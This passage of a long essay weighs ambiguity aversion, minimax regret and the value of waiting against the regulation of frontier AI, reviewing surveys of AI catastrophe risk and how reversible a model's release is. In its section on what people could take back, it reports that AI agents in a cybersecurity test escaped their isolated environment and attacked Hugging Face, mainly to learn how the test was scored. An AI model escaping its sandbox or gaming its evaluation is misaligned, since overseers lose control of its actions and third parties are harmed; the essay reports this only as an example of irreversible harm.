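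The most important reason for insurers to charge more when the odds are unknown is that an unknown rate affects all their customers at once. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a best estimate of 0.1 for the chance of a claim. If 0.1 is a known accident rate and the accidents are independent, the insurer can expect about 1,000 claims and will very rarely see more than 1,100. If the rate is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.15, it will see about 500 claims or about 1,500. The average is still 1,000, but an insurer with enough money for 1,200 claims is safe in the first case and has an even chance of going bankrupt in the second. It has to hold more capital, and it will charge its customers for that. The insurer is averse to large losses that arrive together, much like a regulator who worries about a hundred sites with the same untested design.

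Competition can also raise the price. If ten insurers make different honest guesses at an unknown rate, the customer will probably buy from the one that guessed lowest, which has probably guessed too low. A sensible insurer adds a margin to allow for this, and the margin needs to be larger when the guesses vary more. Customers may also know more about their own risks than the insurer does, in which case those with the worst risks will be the most eager to buy.

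All of these reasons could apply to liability for AI systems. Many firms may depend on the same few models, so a single flaw could lead to claims from all of them, and a model's developer usually knows more about it than an insurer can. An insurer that excluded AI from its policies might therefore be reacting to correlated losses or to its customers' better information, rather than to unknown odds.

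Ambiguity aversion alone does not explain very well why an insurer would refuse cover entirely. Suppose that the insurer and its customer both think the probability of a loss is between 0.05 and 0.15, and that both use the worst-case rule. The insurer will want at least 15 for every 100 of cover. The customer will also assume a probability of 0.15 when considering going without insurance, so it will be willing to pay 15. They can still agree on a price, although it is 50% more than the best estimate would justify.

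## Whether a regulator should act on dislike of unknown odds

Many people dislike unknown odds, a preference called ambiguity aversion. A regulator need not act on every public preference, and should act on this one only if ambiguity aversion is a sensible response to limited evidence. Decision theorists disagree about whether it is. They also disagree about whether an ambiguity-averse person can use new information consistently, which matters because the value of waiting depends on using that information.

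### Evidence that supports no single number

Gilboa and Schmeidler, who devised the worst-case rule, suggested that a player facing Ellsberg's unknown urn has too little information to settle on one probability and so considers several. The philosopher Richard Bradley, in *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2017), also defended the view that a rational person may lack precise probabilities for some events. On this view, a regulator whose evidence puts the chance of harm between 0.05 and 0.15 makes no mistake if it does not pick a single figure.

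The economist Milton Friedman thought we could treat people as if they assigned a probability to every event, because their choices imply one. Sunstein replies that an observer could also work out probabilities from his two Labradors' choices about cars and strangers, yet the dogs still face uncertainty. He also rejects as arbitrary the old rule of treating outcomes as equally likely when nothing favours any of them. The rule's answer does depend on how someone lists the outcomes. If the list is "harmful" and "harmless", the chance of harm is one half, but if it is "severe harm", "mild harm" and "no harm", the chance is two thirds.

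These arguments justify keeping a range of probabilities, but not judging a technology by the worst end of it, since a regulator could accept the same range and give both ends equal weight. In the example, a technology gains 20 if harmless and loses L if harmful, so deploying it breaks even when the probability of harm is 20/(20 + L). If L is below 113, the break-even probability is above 0.15, the top of the range, so deploying has a positive expected value at every probability in the range. If L is above 380, the break-even probability is below 0.05, the bottom of the range, so the expected value is always negative. The weight a regulator gives to the worst end therefore affects the decision only for losses between 113 and 380.

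Sunstein recommends this kind of break-even analysis whenever the range of possible outcomes is known. If a technology such as fracking had costs of $500 million and benefits between $600 million and $500 billion, he would not ban it, even though nobody could assign probabilities within that range.

### When the worst case should govern

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to say when pessimism is reasonable in *A core precautionary principle* (2006). He imagined a choice between two options. One brings either $100 or a bullet, and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Nobody knows the odds in either case. Most people would take the second option, and Gardiner thought that three conditions, which he adapted from the political philosopher John Rawls, explain why:

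1. The person choosing has no reliable information about how likely the outcomes are.
2. The person cares little about what they could gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options have outcomes that the person could hardly accept.

He added that only realistic outcomes count, so a regulator need not guard against every imaginable disaster. He thought that climate change and genetically modified crops plausibly met the conditions.

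These conditions can support a novelty premium, but only for some risks. Suppose that L is a million, so that the gain of 20 is trivial. Deployment then breaks even when the chance of the loss is about 1 in 50,000. An old technology with a well-measured chance of 1 in a million is worth about 19, so the regulator allows it. A new technology has the same best estimate, but the evidence is consistent with a chance as high as 1 in 1,000. At that probability it is worth about −980, so a regulator that follows Gardiner refuses it. If the best estimate for both technologies were 0.1, the regulator would refuse the old one too, and there would be no premium.

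Some philosophers doubt that Gardiner found the right foundation for precaution. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that a handful of practices from navigation match people's intuitions about precaution better than his principle does. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that risk avoidance supports the precautionary principle better than ambiguity aversion does. If that is right, the principle gives no special reason to be strict with new technologies, because someone who avoids risk will be as wary of a large loss with well-known odds as of one with unknown odds.

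Sunstein considers maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It is the worst-case rule with a probability range of 0 to 1. Under maximin, a regulator that can refuse without loss would refuse any technology that might do net harm, however small the harm. In the example, it would set the limit on L at zero, while a regulator that could narrow the range to between 0.05 and 0.15 would set it at 113.

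One objection Sunstein discusses concerns Gardiner's second condition. A society doesn't need a special principle to see that it should remove an unknown chance of catastrophe when doing so costs almost nothing, but in real disputes the precautions are expensive. Gardiner thought the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions, but Sunstein finds it implausible that governments should care little about higher energy prices and the poverty they might cause. He says the same of AI, because eliminating its worst cases would also mean giving up extraordinary gains in money, health and safety.

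He gives an example of a society that faces many possible catastrophes with unknown odds, and an equal number of very bad but not catastrophic hazards with known odds, some as high as 90 percent. It can remove any hazard at a high price. Under maximin, it would spend its money on the catastrophes first and might have nothing left for the hazards that were very likely to occur.

Sunstein nevertheless thinks maximin is sometimes right. He rejects the objection that it assumes infinite risk aversion, because that objection presupposes that the chooser can assign probabilities. He proposes that officials ask how much worse the worst case is than other bad outcomes, and what they would lose by avoiding it. Suppose that allowing a technology would bring at best $2 billion a year and at worst a loss of $10 million. Maximin would require a ban, but a government that can easily bear the loss has little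 reason to impose one. He thinks strong protective measures are reasonable if the worst case is catastrophic, its odds are unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. Such measures would give people peace of mind, and he is willing to accept that society may end up taking too many precautions.

This last step is hard to reconcile with his example of the society that runs out of money. It is reasonable only if such cases are few, and Sunstein expects pure uncertainty to be rare. He thinks regulators can usually at least put a probability within a range, such as 1 to 5 percent. The rule would then apply to few cases, and in those the argument for it depends as much on the size of the harm as on ignorance of the odds.

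### New drugs and unfamiliar hazards

The first argument against acting on this dislike is that some people would be better off if regulators ignored ambiguity. Viscusi and Zeckhauser describe a survey in which 91 American state judges imagined running a drug company and chose which of two chemicals to sell for use in medical scans. The old one killed 1 patient in 100,000. The best estimate for the new one was 1 in 150,000, but some scientists thought the risk was zero and others thought it could be 1 in 50,000. Among 300,000 patients, the old chemical would be expected to kill three and the new one two, but 57 percent of the judges chose the old one.

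A regulator using the worst-case rule would choose it too, because at worst the new chemical would kill six. But the judges mostly explained their choice by the danger of lawsuits, so the survey is weaker evidence of a dislike of unknown odds than it seems. Whatever the judges' motives, Viscusi and Zeckhauser object that a regulator that habitually avoids ambiguous drugs will sometimes approve a drug with a higher expected risk over one with a lower expected risk, and that over many decisions more patients will die.

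They add that when patients can change treatment, an uncertain option is better than a certain one with the same average success rate. Suppose that an old treatment works half the time, and that a new one could work with any probability from 0 to 1, all equally likely. A patient needs treatment twice. Using the old treatment both times brings one success on average. A patient who starts with the new treatment also has a one-half chance of success the first time. If it works, its estimated chance of working again rises to two thirds, and the patient stays with it. If it fails, the patient switches to the old treatment. This plan brings about 1.08 successes on average. A regulator who applies the worst-case rule to the whole range would never allow the first dose, because if the new treatment never works, the plan brings only 0.5 successes on average.

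Randall, in *Ambiguity, learning opportunities and risk-neutral regulation*, replies that the advantage comes from learning and switching, and that ambiguity itself has no value. He compares games in which a player draws ten balls and earns $10 for each yellow one. An urn with an unknown share of yellow balls is worth no more on average than one that is half yellow, unless the player can change urns after seeing a few draws. It may be worth less to someone averse to ambiguity. He adds that the gain from trying something shrinks as the possible penalty grows, so a person paid by the step to walk blindfolded towards a cliff might do best not to start.

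Viscusi and Zeckhauser also count a death caused by a drug the same as a death that a drug would have prevented. Randall thinks the public has good reasons to want regulators to give more weight to harm from treatment. People feel more responsible for harm that follows from their own action, and they will not bother with treatments that barely improve their prospects. These reasons might justify strict limits, but they apply to familiar drugs as well as new ones, so they do not support a novelty premium.

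The same dispute arises in environmental regulation. In *The Perils of Prudence*, Nichols and Zeckhauser described agencies choosing between assumptions that implied 1 cancer per 100,000 people and others that implied 1 per 10,000. They wrote that most agencies would use the higher figure even if it was much less likely to be accurate. Caution can also accumulate unnoticed. Viscusi and Zeckhauser explain that if analysts use a high estimate for each of several factors and multiply them, the result can lie beyond the 99th percentile of the possible risks.

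Viscusi warned in *Responsible precautions for uncertain environmental risks* that policies driven by reactions to ambiguity, such as ambiguity about the weedkiller atrazine in drinking water, may misallocate regulators' resources. Suppose that one hazard reliably kills ten people a year, while another kills five according to the best estimate but might kill twenty. An agency that can remove only one, and ranks them by their worst cases, will remove the second and save an average of five people a year instead of ten.

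### When refusing is ambiguous too

Refusing a technology is often risky, although the examples so far have treated it as safe. Suppose the technology is a vaccine against a disease that would cause society a loss of 60. The probability that the disease arrives could be anything from 0 to 1, with a best estimate of 0.5. The vaccine would prevent the whole loss, but it might be harmful, with a probability between 0.05 and 0.15 and a best estimate of 0.1.

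A regulator that uses best estimates values refusal at −30 and deployment at 18 − 0.1L, so it should allow the vaccine if L is below 480. A regulator that uses the worst-case rule values refusal at −60 and deployment at 17 − 0.15L, so its limit is about 513. Here ambiguity aversion makes the regulator more lenient. If the probability of the disease were known to be one half, the worst-case limit would be about 313, so the ambiguity about the disease raises it by 200.

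Climate policy is similar, because carrying on as before is the option with the unknown odds. Randall cites work by Antony Millner and colleagues, who assumed that people are averse to ambiguity and found that cutting emissions becomes more valuable as that aversion increases, and in some plausible cases far more valuable.

The novelty premium remains in the vaccine example, though. An old vaccine with a well-established 0.1 chance of harm is worth 18 − 0.1L even in the worst case, so its worst-case limit is 780, about one and a half times the new vaccine's. A regulator that dislikes unknown odds would prefer the old vaccine to the new one, but it would choose either vaccine over doing nothing for a wider range of losses than a regulator without that dislike would. Ambiguity aversion can justify a stricter limit on the new technology than on the old, but it cannot show that both limits should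 be strict.

### Minimax regret

Some economists think a regulator without reliable probabilities should compare each option with what would have been best in hindsight. An option's regret in a given state of the world is the best payoff available in that state minus the option's own payoff. Under minimax regret, the regulator chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

Let L be 100, and suppose nobody can say anything about whether the technology is harmful. If the regulator refuses and the technology is harmless, the regret is 20. If the regulator deploys and it is harmful, the regret is 100. Now suppose that the regulator can give the technology to a share x of the population, and that benefits and losses are proportional to x. The regrets are

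- if the technology is harmless: 20(1 − x)
- if the technology is harmful: 100x

The larger of the two regrets is smallest where they are equal, at x = 1/6. The regulator then gives the technology to one person in six, and its regret is about 17 in either state. Under maximin, it would give the technology to nobody.

The economist Charles Manski showed in *Diversified Treatment under Ambiguity* (2009) that this result is general. If the evidence does not establish which of two treatments is better, and one person's treatment does not affect anyone else, a planner who follows minimax regret gives each treatment to part of the population. He compared this to an investor's decision to hold several assets. He also proposed that the Food and Drug Administration allow limited sales of a new drug during trials, so that more people could receive it as the evidence improved.

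If the regulator's evidence places the probability of harm between 0.05 and 0.15, it can measure regret in expected values at each probability in the range. The share that should get the new technology is then (19 − 0.05L)/(2 + 0.1L) for losses between 113 and 380:

| Loss if harmful (L) | Old technology | New technology, worst-case rule | New technology, minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | everyone | everyone | everyone |
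| 150 | everyone | nobody | 68 percent |
| 200 | nobody | nobody | 41 percent |
| 300 | nobody | nobody | 13 percent |
| 400 | nobody | nobody | nobody |

The new technology is treated more strictly than the old one when L is below 180 and more loosely when L is above 180. If the regulator must allow the technology for everyone or for nobody, deploying leads to less regret below 180 and refusing leads to less regret above it, so the old and new technologies have the same limit and the premium disappears. With a lopsided range around the same best estimate, such as 0.05 to 0.25, the all-or-nothing limit falls to 113.

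Like a pilot, partial deployment helps only if a small release does only a small part of the harm.

Minimax regret also has a defect that the worst-case rule lacks, because adding an option that nobody chooses can change the decision. Suppose that L is 15 and the choice is all or nothing. The largest regret is 15 from deploying and 20 from refusing, so the regulator deploys. Now add an investment in clean-up equipment, which would gain 10 if the technology is harmful and lose 10 if it is harmless. The best payoff in the harmful state is now 10, so the largest regret from deploying rises to 25. The largest regret is still 20 from refusing and is 30 from investing. The regulator therefore refuses the technology, although it has learned nothing new about the technology and does not make the investment.

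### Plans that come apart

Ambiguity aversion also causes trouble when a regulator makes a series of decisions. Al-Najjar and Weinstein, in *The ambiguity aversion literature* (2009), argued that anyone who accepts the typical choices in Ellsberg's experiments as rational must also accept behaviour that most economists would call absurd, including turning down information.

Ellsberg's three-colour urn, with its 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow ones, shows how this happens. The typical player prefers bet IV, which pays $100 on black or yellow and has a known two-thirds chance of winning, to bet III, which pays $100 on red or yellow and may have only a one-third chance. Now suppose the player will find out whether the ball is yellow before choosing. If it is, both bets win. If it is not, bet III wins on red and bet IV wins on black. A non-yellow ball has at least a one-third chance of being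 red, because there are 30 red balls and at most 60 black ones, but its chance of being black could be zero. A player who updates every probability in the range on learning that the ball is not yellow, and then applies the worst-case rule, therefore switches to III.

A player who foresees this knows that the information will lead them to choose bet III, which looked worse at the start. Judged from the start, the information lowers the value of the gamble from about $67 to $33, so the player would pay up to about $33 not to hear it. A player who assigns a single probability to each outcome would never pay to avoid information, since they could always ignore it.

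Information can also make a precise estimate vague, which philosophers call dilation. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and a second coin whose chance of landing heads, q, could be anything from 0 to 1, and reports only whether the two match. Because the first coin is fair, the chance of a match is one half whatever q is. If the coins match, the first shows heads exactly when the second does, so the probability that the first shows heads is now q. If they differ, it is 1 − q. Either way, the probability that the fair coin shows heads has gone from exactly one half to anything between 0 and 1.

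Suppose the listener can take either $40 for certain or $100 if the fair coin shows heads. Before the report, the bet is worth $50. After either report, the bet is worth nothing in the worst case, so the listener takes the $40 and would have paid up to $10 not to hear the report.

A safety test that nobody has properly validated could do the same to a regulator. Suppose that a technology has a well-supported 0.1 chance of being harmful, so the limit on L is 180. A new test gives the right answer with a probability between 0.4 and 0.9. If the test indicates harm, the probability of harm could be as high as 0.5, and the worst-case limit falls to 20. If the test indicates safety, the probability of harm could be between about 0.01 and 0.14, and the limit falls to 120. The regulator therefore becomes stricter whichever result the test gives. If the regulator knew that the test was at least as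 good as chance, with a reliability between 0.5 and 0.9, a reassuring result would leave the limit at 180.

The argument for waiting assumes that information cannot make the decision-maker worse off. A regulator that justifies a novelty premium both by the unknown odds and by the information that waiting will bring therefore has to explain why it would want that information.

### Three replies

Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider kept the worst-case rule but restricted the sets of probabilities it can be used with. The set has to include every combination of a probability for the next piece of news with a probability for what follows. In the urn, the player would have to combine any chance of yellow from 0 to two thirds with any chance, from one third to 1, that a non-yellow ball is red. A player who plans with such a set never wants to change the plan when that news arrives, and so has no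 reason to refuse it. But this consistency requires the player to ignore the fact that a third of the balls are red, because the set now includes the possibility that all of them are. Bet IV, which has exactly a two-thirds chance of winning, is then worth nothing in the worst case, and the player prefers III from the start.

Siniscalchi (2009), in *Two out of three ain't bad*, defended players who refuse the information. They give up the news so that they can carry out the plan they thought best. If they could commit to bet IV in advance, the news would do them no harm, and in other problems it would help. He compared them to a smoker who flushes away his cigarettes. Al-Najjar and Weinstein had rejected this comparison because a craving is a fact about the body, while players make up their model of the odds and can revise it. Siniscalchi answered that if people have reconsidered their preferences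 and kept them, a theorist who objects is only expressing a different taste.

He also discussed keeping to the original plan without binding oneself, by letting the plan influence how one interprets new information. He found this troubling, because two people who received the same information could then see different amounts of ambiguity in it. Similarly, two agencies with the same evidence and options might set different limits because they had once made different plans.

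Siniscalchi's defence may suit a regulator better than a gambler, because governments can bind themselves with a law that specifies in advance which test results would change a limit, and by how much. In the test example, an agency bound to ignore a test of unknown quality would keep its limit at 180. But the agency would then have to defend a technology that had just failed a test, and a later government could repeal the law.

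In *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (2016), Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele accepted that someone without precise probabilities may sometimes reasonably avoid free evidence. They preferred decision rules that permit this to rules that require it. One permissive rule allows any option that is best under at least one probability in the range. In the coin example, this rule would let the listener keep the bet after either report, so the listener would not need to avoid the report.

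Under the permissive rule, unknown odds would allow a novelty premium but not require one, which is a drawback for anyone seeking such a premium. With a range from 0.05 to 0.15, the regulator may either deploy or refuse whenever L is between 113 and 380. For losses between 113 and 180, refusing the new technology while allowing the old would be reasonable, but so would allowing both.

### Ambiguity and the timing of a decision

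These reversals do not occur if research will reveal for certain whether the technology is harmful, because the regulator's range after the news is then a single number, either 0 or 1. Waiting is worth 10(1 − p) when the probability of harm is p, which is 8.5 at the worst value of 0.15. Deploying now is worth 17 − 0.15L in the worst case. The two are equal when L is about 57, so that is the limit. The prospect of news alone lowers the limit from 180 to 90, and ambiguity aversion alone lowers it to 113. Together they lower it by a factor of just over three.

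Ambiguity does not always favour waiting in this way. Nishimura and Ozaki, in *Irreversible Investment and Knightian Uncertainty* (2007), modelled a firm that can make an irreversible investment but does not know how fast its profits will grow. Greater risk raises the value of the option to invest, because the firm can stay out if profits turn out badly. Greater ambiguity lowers that value, because a firm using the worst-case rule assumes slow growth. Both make the firm wait for a higher current profit before it invests.

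Miao and Wang, in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Option Exercise* (2011), found that ambiguity can hasten or delay an irreversible decision, depending on whether there is more ambiguity about what happens after the decision or about what happens if the firm keeps waiting. If investing would resolve all the ambiguity, a firm that dislikes unknown odds invests sooner, because only waiting is ambiguous. In the extreme, it may invest as soon as the project is worth more than it costs, as if it had no option to wait.

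In the technology example, the doubt about waiting is whether research will settle the question during the delay. Suppose that the best estimate of that chance is one half, but that it could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. The worst-case limits on L are:

| | Research has a 0.5 chance of an answer | Chance could be 0.2 to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance of harm is 0.1** | 135 | 162 |
| **Chance of harm could be 0.05 to 0.15** | 85 | 102 |

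Ambiguity about the technology lowers the limit, but ambiguity about the research raises it by a fifth, because a regulator that dislikes unknown odds doubts that the delay will produce an answer. If the chance of an answer could be as low as zero, the regulator would see no benefit in the delay, and the limit would return to 113, the figure for a regulator that expects to learn nothing. Such a regulator therefore has more reason to wait if it knows which studies researchers will carry out during the delay and how likely they are to succeed.

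## Whether the risks of frontier AI are unquantified and irreversible

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. The argument from unknown odds applies to these models only where the evidence does not establish the probability of harm, and the argument for waiting applies only where people cannot undo the harm or the step that leads to it. Neither condition holds for every harm or step that frontier AI involves.

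### How far apart the estimates are

The most quoted figures come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Among other things, it asks how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 percent in the 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). AI Impacts ran the latest round in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. According to a report in the Hungarian outlet Portfolio, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), it wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues, about a tenth replied, and 1,580 remained in the analysis. The median answer had risen to 10 percent, and the mean was 18.3 percent. The commentator Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on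 AI Doom?*, notes that a quarter of the answers were at or below 1 percent and a quarter at or above 25 percent, and concludes that the field cannot agree on anything.

Other surveys define the catastrophe differently. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed a panel of AI experts in May and June 2026. They estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, with separate answers for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. In 2023 the same institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk, most of them forecasters with strong records, and 11 who were worried about it. It reported the gap between the two groups in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds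 of AI risk. Its definition of catastrophe was much broader and could include more than $100 billion of damage or a collapse of democratic norms.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 (AI Impacts) | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date given | Median 10 percent |
| AI experts, 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI catastrophe killing over 10 percent of people, by 2100 | Median 2 percent if progress is slow, 10 percent if rapid |
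| Sceptical group, 2023 (Forecasting Research Institute) | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12 percent |
| Worried group, 2023 (Forecasting Research Institute) | The same | 20 percent |
| 272 experts (MIT) | Catastrophe in the broad sense by 2030, if nobody adds new safeguards | At least 10 percent for each of 18 risks |

Estimates from well-known individuals are even further apart. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99 percent, Elon Musk at about 20, the Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei at 10 to 25 and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton at 10 to 20. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, calls any figure a wild guess but thinks the danger is much smaller than that of a nuclear holocaust. Some of them mean extinction, others the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje,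 tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report, describes interviews in which Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about one half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 percent or more, which he called absurdly high. The interviewers admitted that their sample was unrepresentative.

The answers depend heavily on who replies. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that when the organisers of a Harvard event on AI risk asked their audience a version of the AI Impacts question, the median answer was between 40 and 60 percent. People who go to such an event are probably more worried than most. The AI Impacts sample, by contrast, underrepresents researchers at the leading companies, who now publish less at the venues it draws on.

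The estimates depend just as much on how risk is defined. The median answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel imply about a 15 percent chance, by 2031, of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. MIT's experts gave each of 18 risks at least a 10 percent chance by 2030. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one occurring would be about 85 percent. They overlap, so the true figure is lower, but the two panels were estimating different things.

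Language models agree about the risk more closely than human researchers do. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the AI Impacts question to 241 models. Ninety percent of them answered between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, while 90 percent of the human researchers in 2023 answered between 0 and 70 percent. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written, including the published polls. An official who consulted several chatbots would therefore find a consensus that does not exist among the experts.

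### Why these are not ordinary risk estimates

Experts can disagree about a risk because some of them have not looked at evidence that would settle it. For AI catastrophe, there is little evidence of the usual kind. When a new drug may damage the liver, doctors know what liver damage looks like and how to count it, and are unsure only how often it will occur. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) uses this comparison to argue that frontier AI goes beyond Knight's uncertainty, in which people can at least list the possible events, because some of AI's possible harms are ones nobody has imagined. Forecasters with good records do not solve this problem, since they earned those records on questions that have been answered.

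The estimates also depend on disputed models of how AI will develop. In the 2026 panel, the median forecast chance of catastrophe by 2030 was 0.08 percent under slow progress and 1 percent under rapid progress. Forecasters also disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a very large one. Low forecasts are hard for regulators to use because they may already assume strict regulation. The same panel gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. If officials decided not to regulate because an estimate was low, the actual risk might be higher than the estimate.

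Even a sound survey can only report what researchers believe, and small changes in wording can change their answers greatly. In the December 2024 survey, the researchers' estimates implied an even chance by 2042 that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked instead when every occupation could be automated, the date was 2098. The two questions are close to equivalent, and AI Impacts could not fully explain the difference. In the 2023 round, a similar change of wording had moved the median by more than 69 years, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader replied to critics that misunderstandings had led people to underrate the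 method.

Direct measurement of the models might replace some of this opinion, but it is least reliable for the newest ones. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete half the time, counted in hours of skilled human work. In "Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models" (May 2026), METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and the strongest model it had tested was already at that limit. Developers often report only that they cannot rule out a danger. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons. In August 2026, Reuters reported OpenAI's statement that it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model Astra had reached the company's highest level of cyber capability.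 A few weeks later, OpenAI decided that Astra had reached that level. Being unable to rule out a danger gives a regulator a reason for care but not a probability, since it could be true whether the chance is 2 percent or 60 percent.

How much this ignorance matters depends on the size of the loss. Suppose, as a simplification, that the published estimates applied to the technology used as an example throughout, which yields 20 if harmless. With a known chance of 0.1, the limit on L is 180. A regulator who applied the worst-case rule to the middle half of the 2024 answers, from 1 to 25 percent, would set the limit at 60. Using the middle 90 percent of the 2023 answers, which go up to 70 percent, would lower it to about 9, and including Yampolskiy's estimate would lower it to almost zero. The limit under this rule therefore depends on the most pessimistic estimate the regulator chooses to include.

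As with the range from 0.05 to 0.15, the disagreement stops mattering when the loss is very large. The technology is not worth accepting if L is more than four times the benefits at the worried group's 20 percent, or more than about 830 times the benefits at the sceptics' 0.12 percent. Someone who counts human extinction as a loss a million times as large as the benefits would refuse on either figure, and would refuse an old technology with the same odds. One of Hanania's readers similarly argued that a 2 percent and a 17 percent chance of extinction call for much the same policy. The spread of estimates therefore supports a premium only if the loss is intermediate or the plausible range includes probabilities far below the sceptics' estimate.

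### An attempt to put numbers on imagined disasters

Carpenter and colleagues think that people can estimate such risks, at least in part, and their model is an exercise that American insurers already carry out. Under a federal terrorism insurance programme, the Treasury sends insurers a detailed fictional attack and asks what it would cost them. In one, a car bomb with 100 pounds of TNT scatters radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta at eleven on a Tuesday morning. Carpenter and colleagues propose doing the same for AI, in repeated rounds:

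1. An agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, such as a terrorist using an AI model to choose and make a nerve agent and spreading it on the New York subway.
2. A separate group of underwriters, the people who price risks for insurers, estimates how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost.
3. The agency combines these figures with estimates from real events, publishes the result and writes another story.

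If underwriters expect event k to happen λₖ times a year and to cost ξₖ each time, the expected yearly loss is the sum of λₖξₖ over all the events that people have observed or imagined. An analyst who does not speculate systematically will still think of some imagined events. If πₖ is the chance of thinking of event k, that analyst's total is too low by an average of

(1 − πₖ)λₖξₖ

for each one. Suppose underwriters put a scenario at 1 in 500 a year and its cost at $200 billion. It adds $400 million to the expected yearly loss. An analyst with a one-in-four chance of thinking of it would on average miss $300 million of that.

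Writers and underwriters are kept separate to prevent alarm as well as complacency. Underwriters who had no part in writing a lurid story can estimate that its events would be very infrequent. Carpenter and colleagues add that a simulated end of the world should not by itself lead to the strictest regulation, because people would respond to the danger as it developed.

The proposal is more convincing about costs than about frequencies. Insurers know what they have insured in central Atlanta, so they can work out what a given bomb would cost them. In its exercise, the Treasury mainly asks for those losses and does not ask how likely the bomb is. For AI, the evidence leaves the frequency open, and the precedent does not help to estimate it. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check an estimate against a catastrophe that has not happened. Their model assumes that errors in the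 estimated losses average out to zero, which fails if all the underwriters make the same mistake.

The paper lists other limits of the method. Writers may keep producing variations on disasters they have already heard of. Real disasters may come in clusters, while the basic model treats them as independent. A hostile AI system might avoid the plans that people had written down, and human attackers could learn from the stories too. Some events will remain unimagined however many rounds take place. The method would give a regulator a better-argued best estimate and a list of things to guard against, but the range around the estimate would still be wide.

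Developers or auditors can measure many AI harms, such as how much more often a system makes mistakes for one group of people than another, or how often it leaks personal data. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, against $10.3 billion in 2022. Those totals do not separate out the part that AI contributed, but forecasters can check their predictions against them. The 2026 panel expected losses of $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. The higher forecast is 52 percent above the lower one, whereas the same panel's two figures for catastrophe by 2100 differ by a factor of five. For fraud or biased decisions, a regulator can use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, with little or no premium for unknown odds.

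### What people could take back

Whether people can undo a step with frontier AI depends mainly on who holds the model's weights.

A developer that has not released a model can stop training it and delete the weights, though it loses the money it has spent and its staff keep what they have learned. But an unreleased model can still do harm outside the company. SMARTmania reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test got out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored. Switching off the agents could end the attack but not undo the break-in.

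Most people use frontier models through a website or programming interface, while the weights stay on computers that the developer controls, so the developer can withdraw a model by refusing requests. On June 12, 2026, the US government issued an export-control directive that suspended access by any foreign national to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, as the Forecasting Research Institute noted. Both models were already out, so the order shows that a government can restrict a hosted model after release. It could not retrieve anything users had already obtained, such as code, advice or text. That usually matters little, but it would matter a great deal if one user had already received working instructions for a weapon. Withdrawal works only if somebody notices the danger before the harm, so a hosted release can lead to an irreversible loss even though the developer can withdraw the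 model.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them and run the model on their own machines. Taking the model back would require finding and deleting every copy, including altered or hidden ones, which no government could do. Users can also strip out the safeguards, and the developer cannot force them back in with a later update. Weights do not copy themselves as a self-spreading organism does, so the harm depends on what people do with them. Defenders can sometimes reduce that harm later, for example by repairing the software flaws that the model is good at finding, but the repairs have to succeed wherever the model might be used.

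The earlier calculation for partial recovery shows how much the route of release could matter. With a 0.1 chance of harm, the limit on L was 360 if withdrawal avoided three quarters of the loss, as cutting off access to a hosted model might, and 90 if it avoided none, as with published weights. Publication might also raise the chance of harm, which would widen the gap. A developer that holds weights back can easily reverse the decision by publishing them next year, though this would mean losing a year of whatever benefits publication would have brought.

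Stealing a model's weights has much the same effect as publishing them, except that fewer people may hold the copies and they have reason to hide them. The closest public case is the leak of Meta's LLaMA model in early 2023. Meta gave the weights to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them on a file-sharing network. Meta could ask websites to remove the files but could not recall the copies. Deleting a model reverses its training only if no copy exists outside the developer's control. Developers don't choose to have weights stolen, so a regulator has to act earlier, when the developer trains a model and decides how well to guard it.

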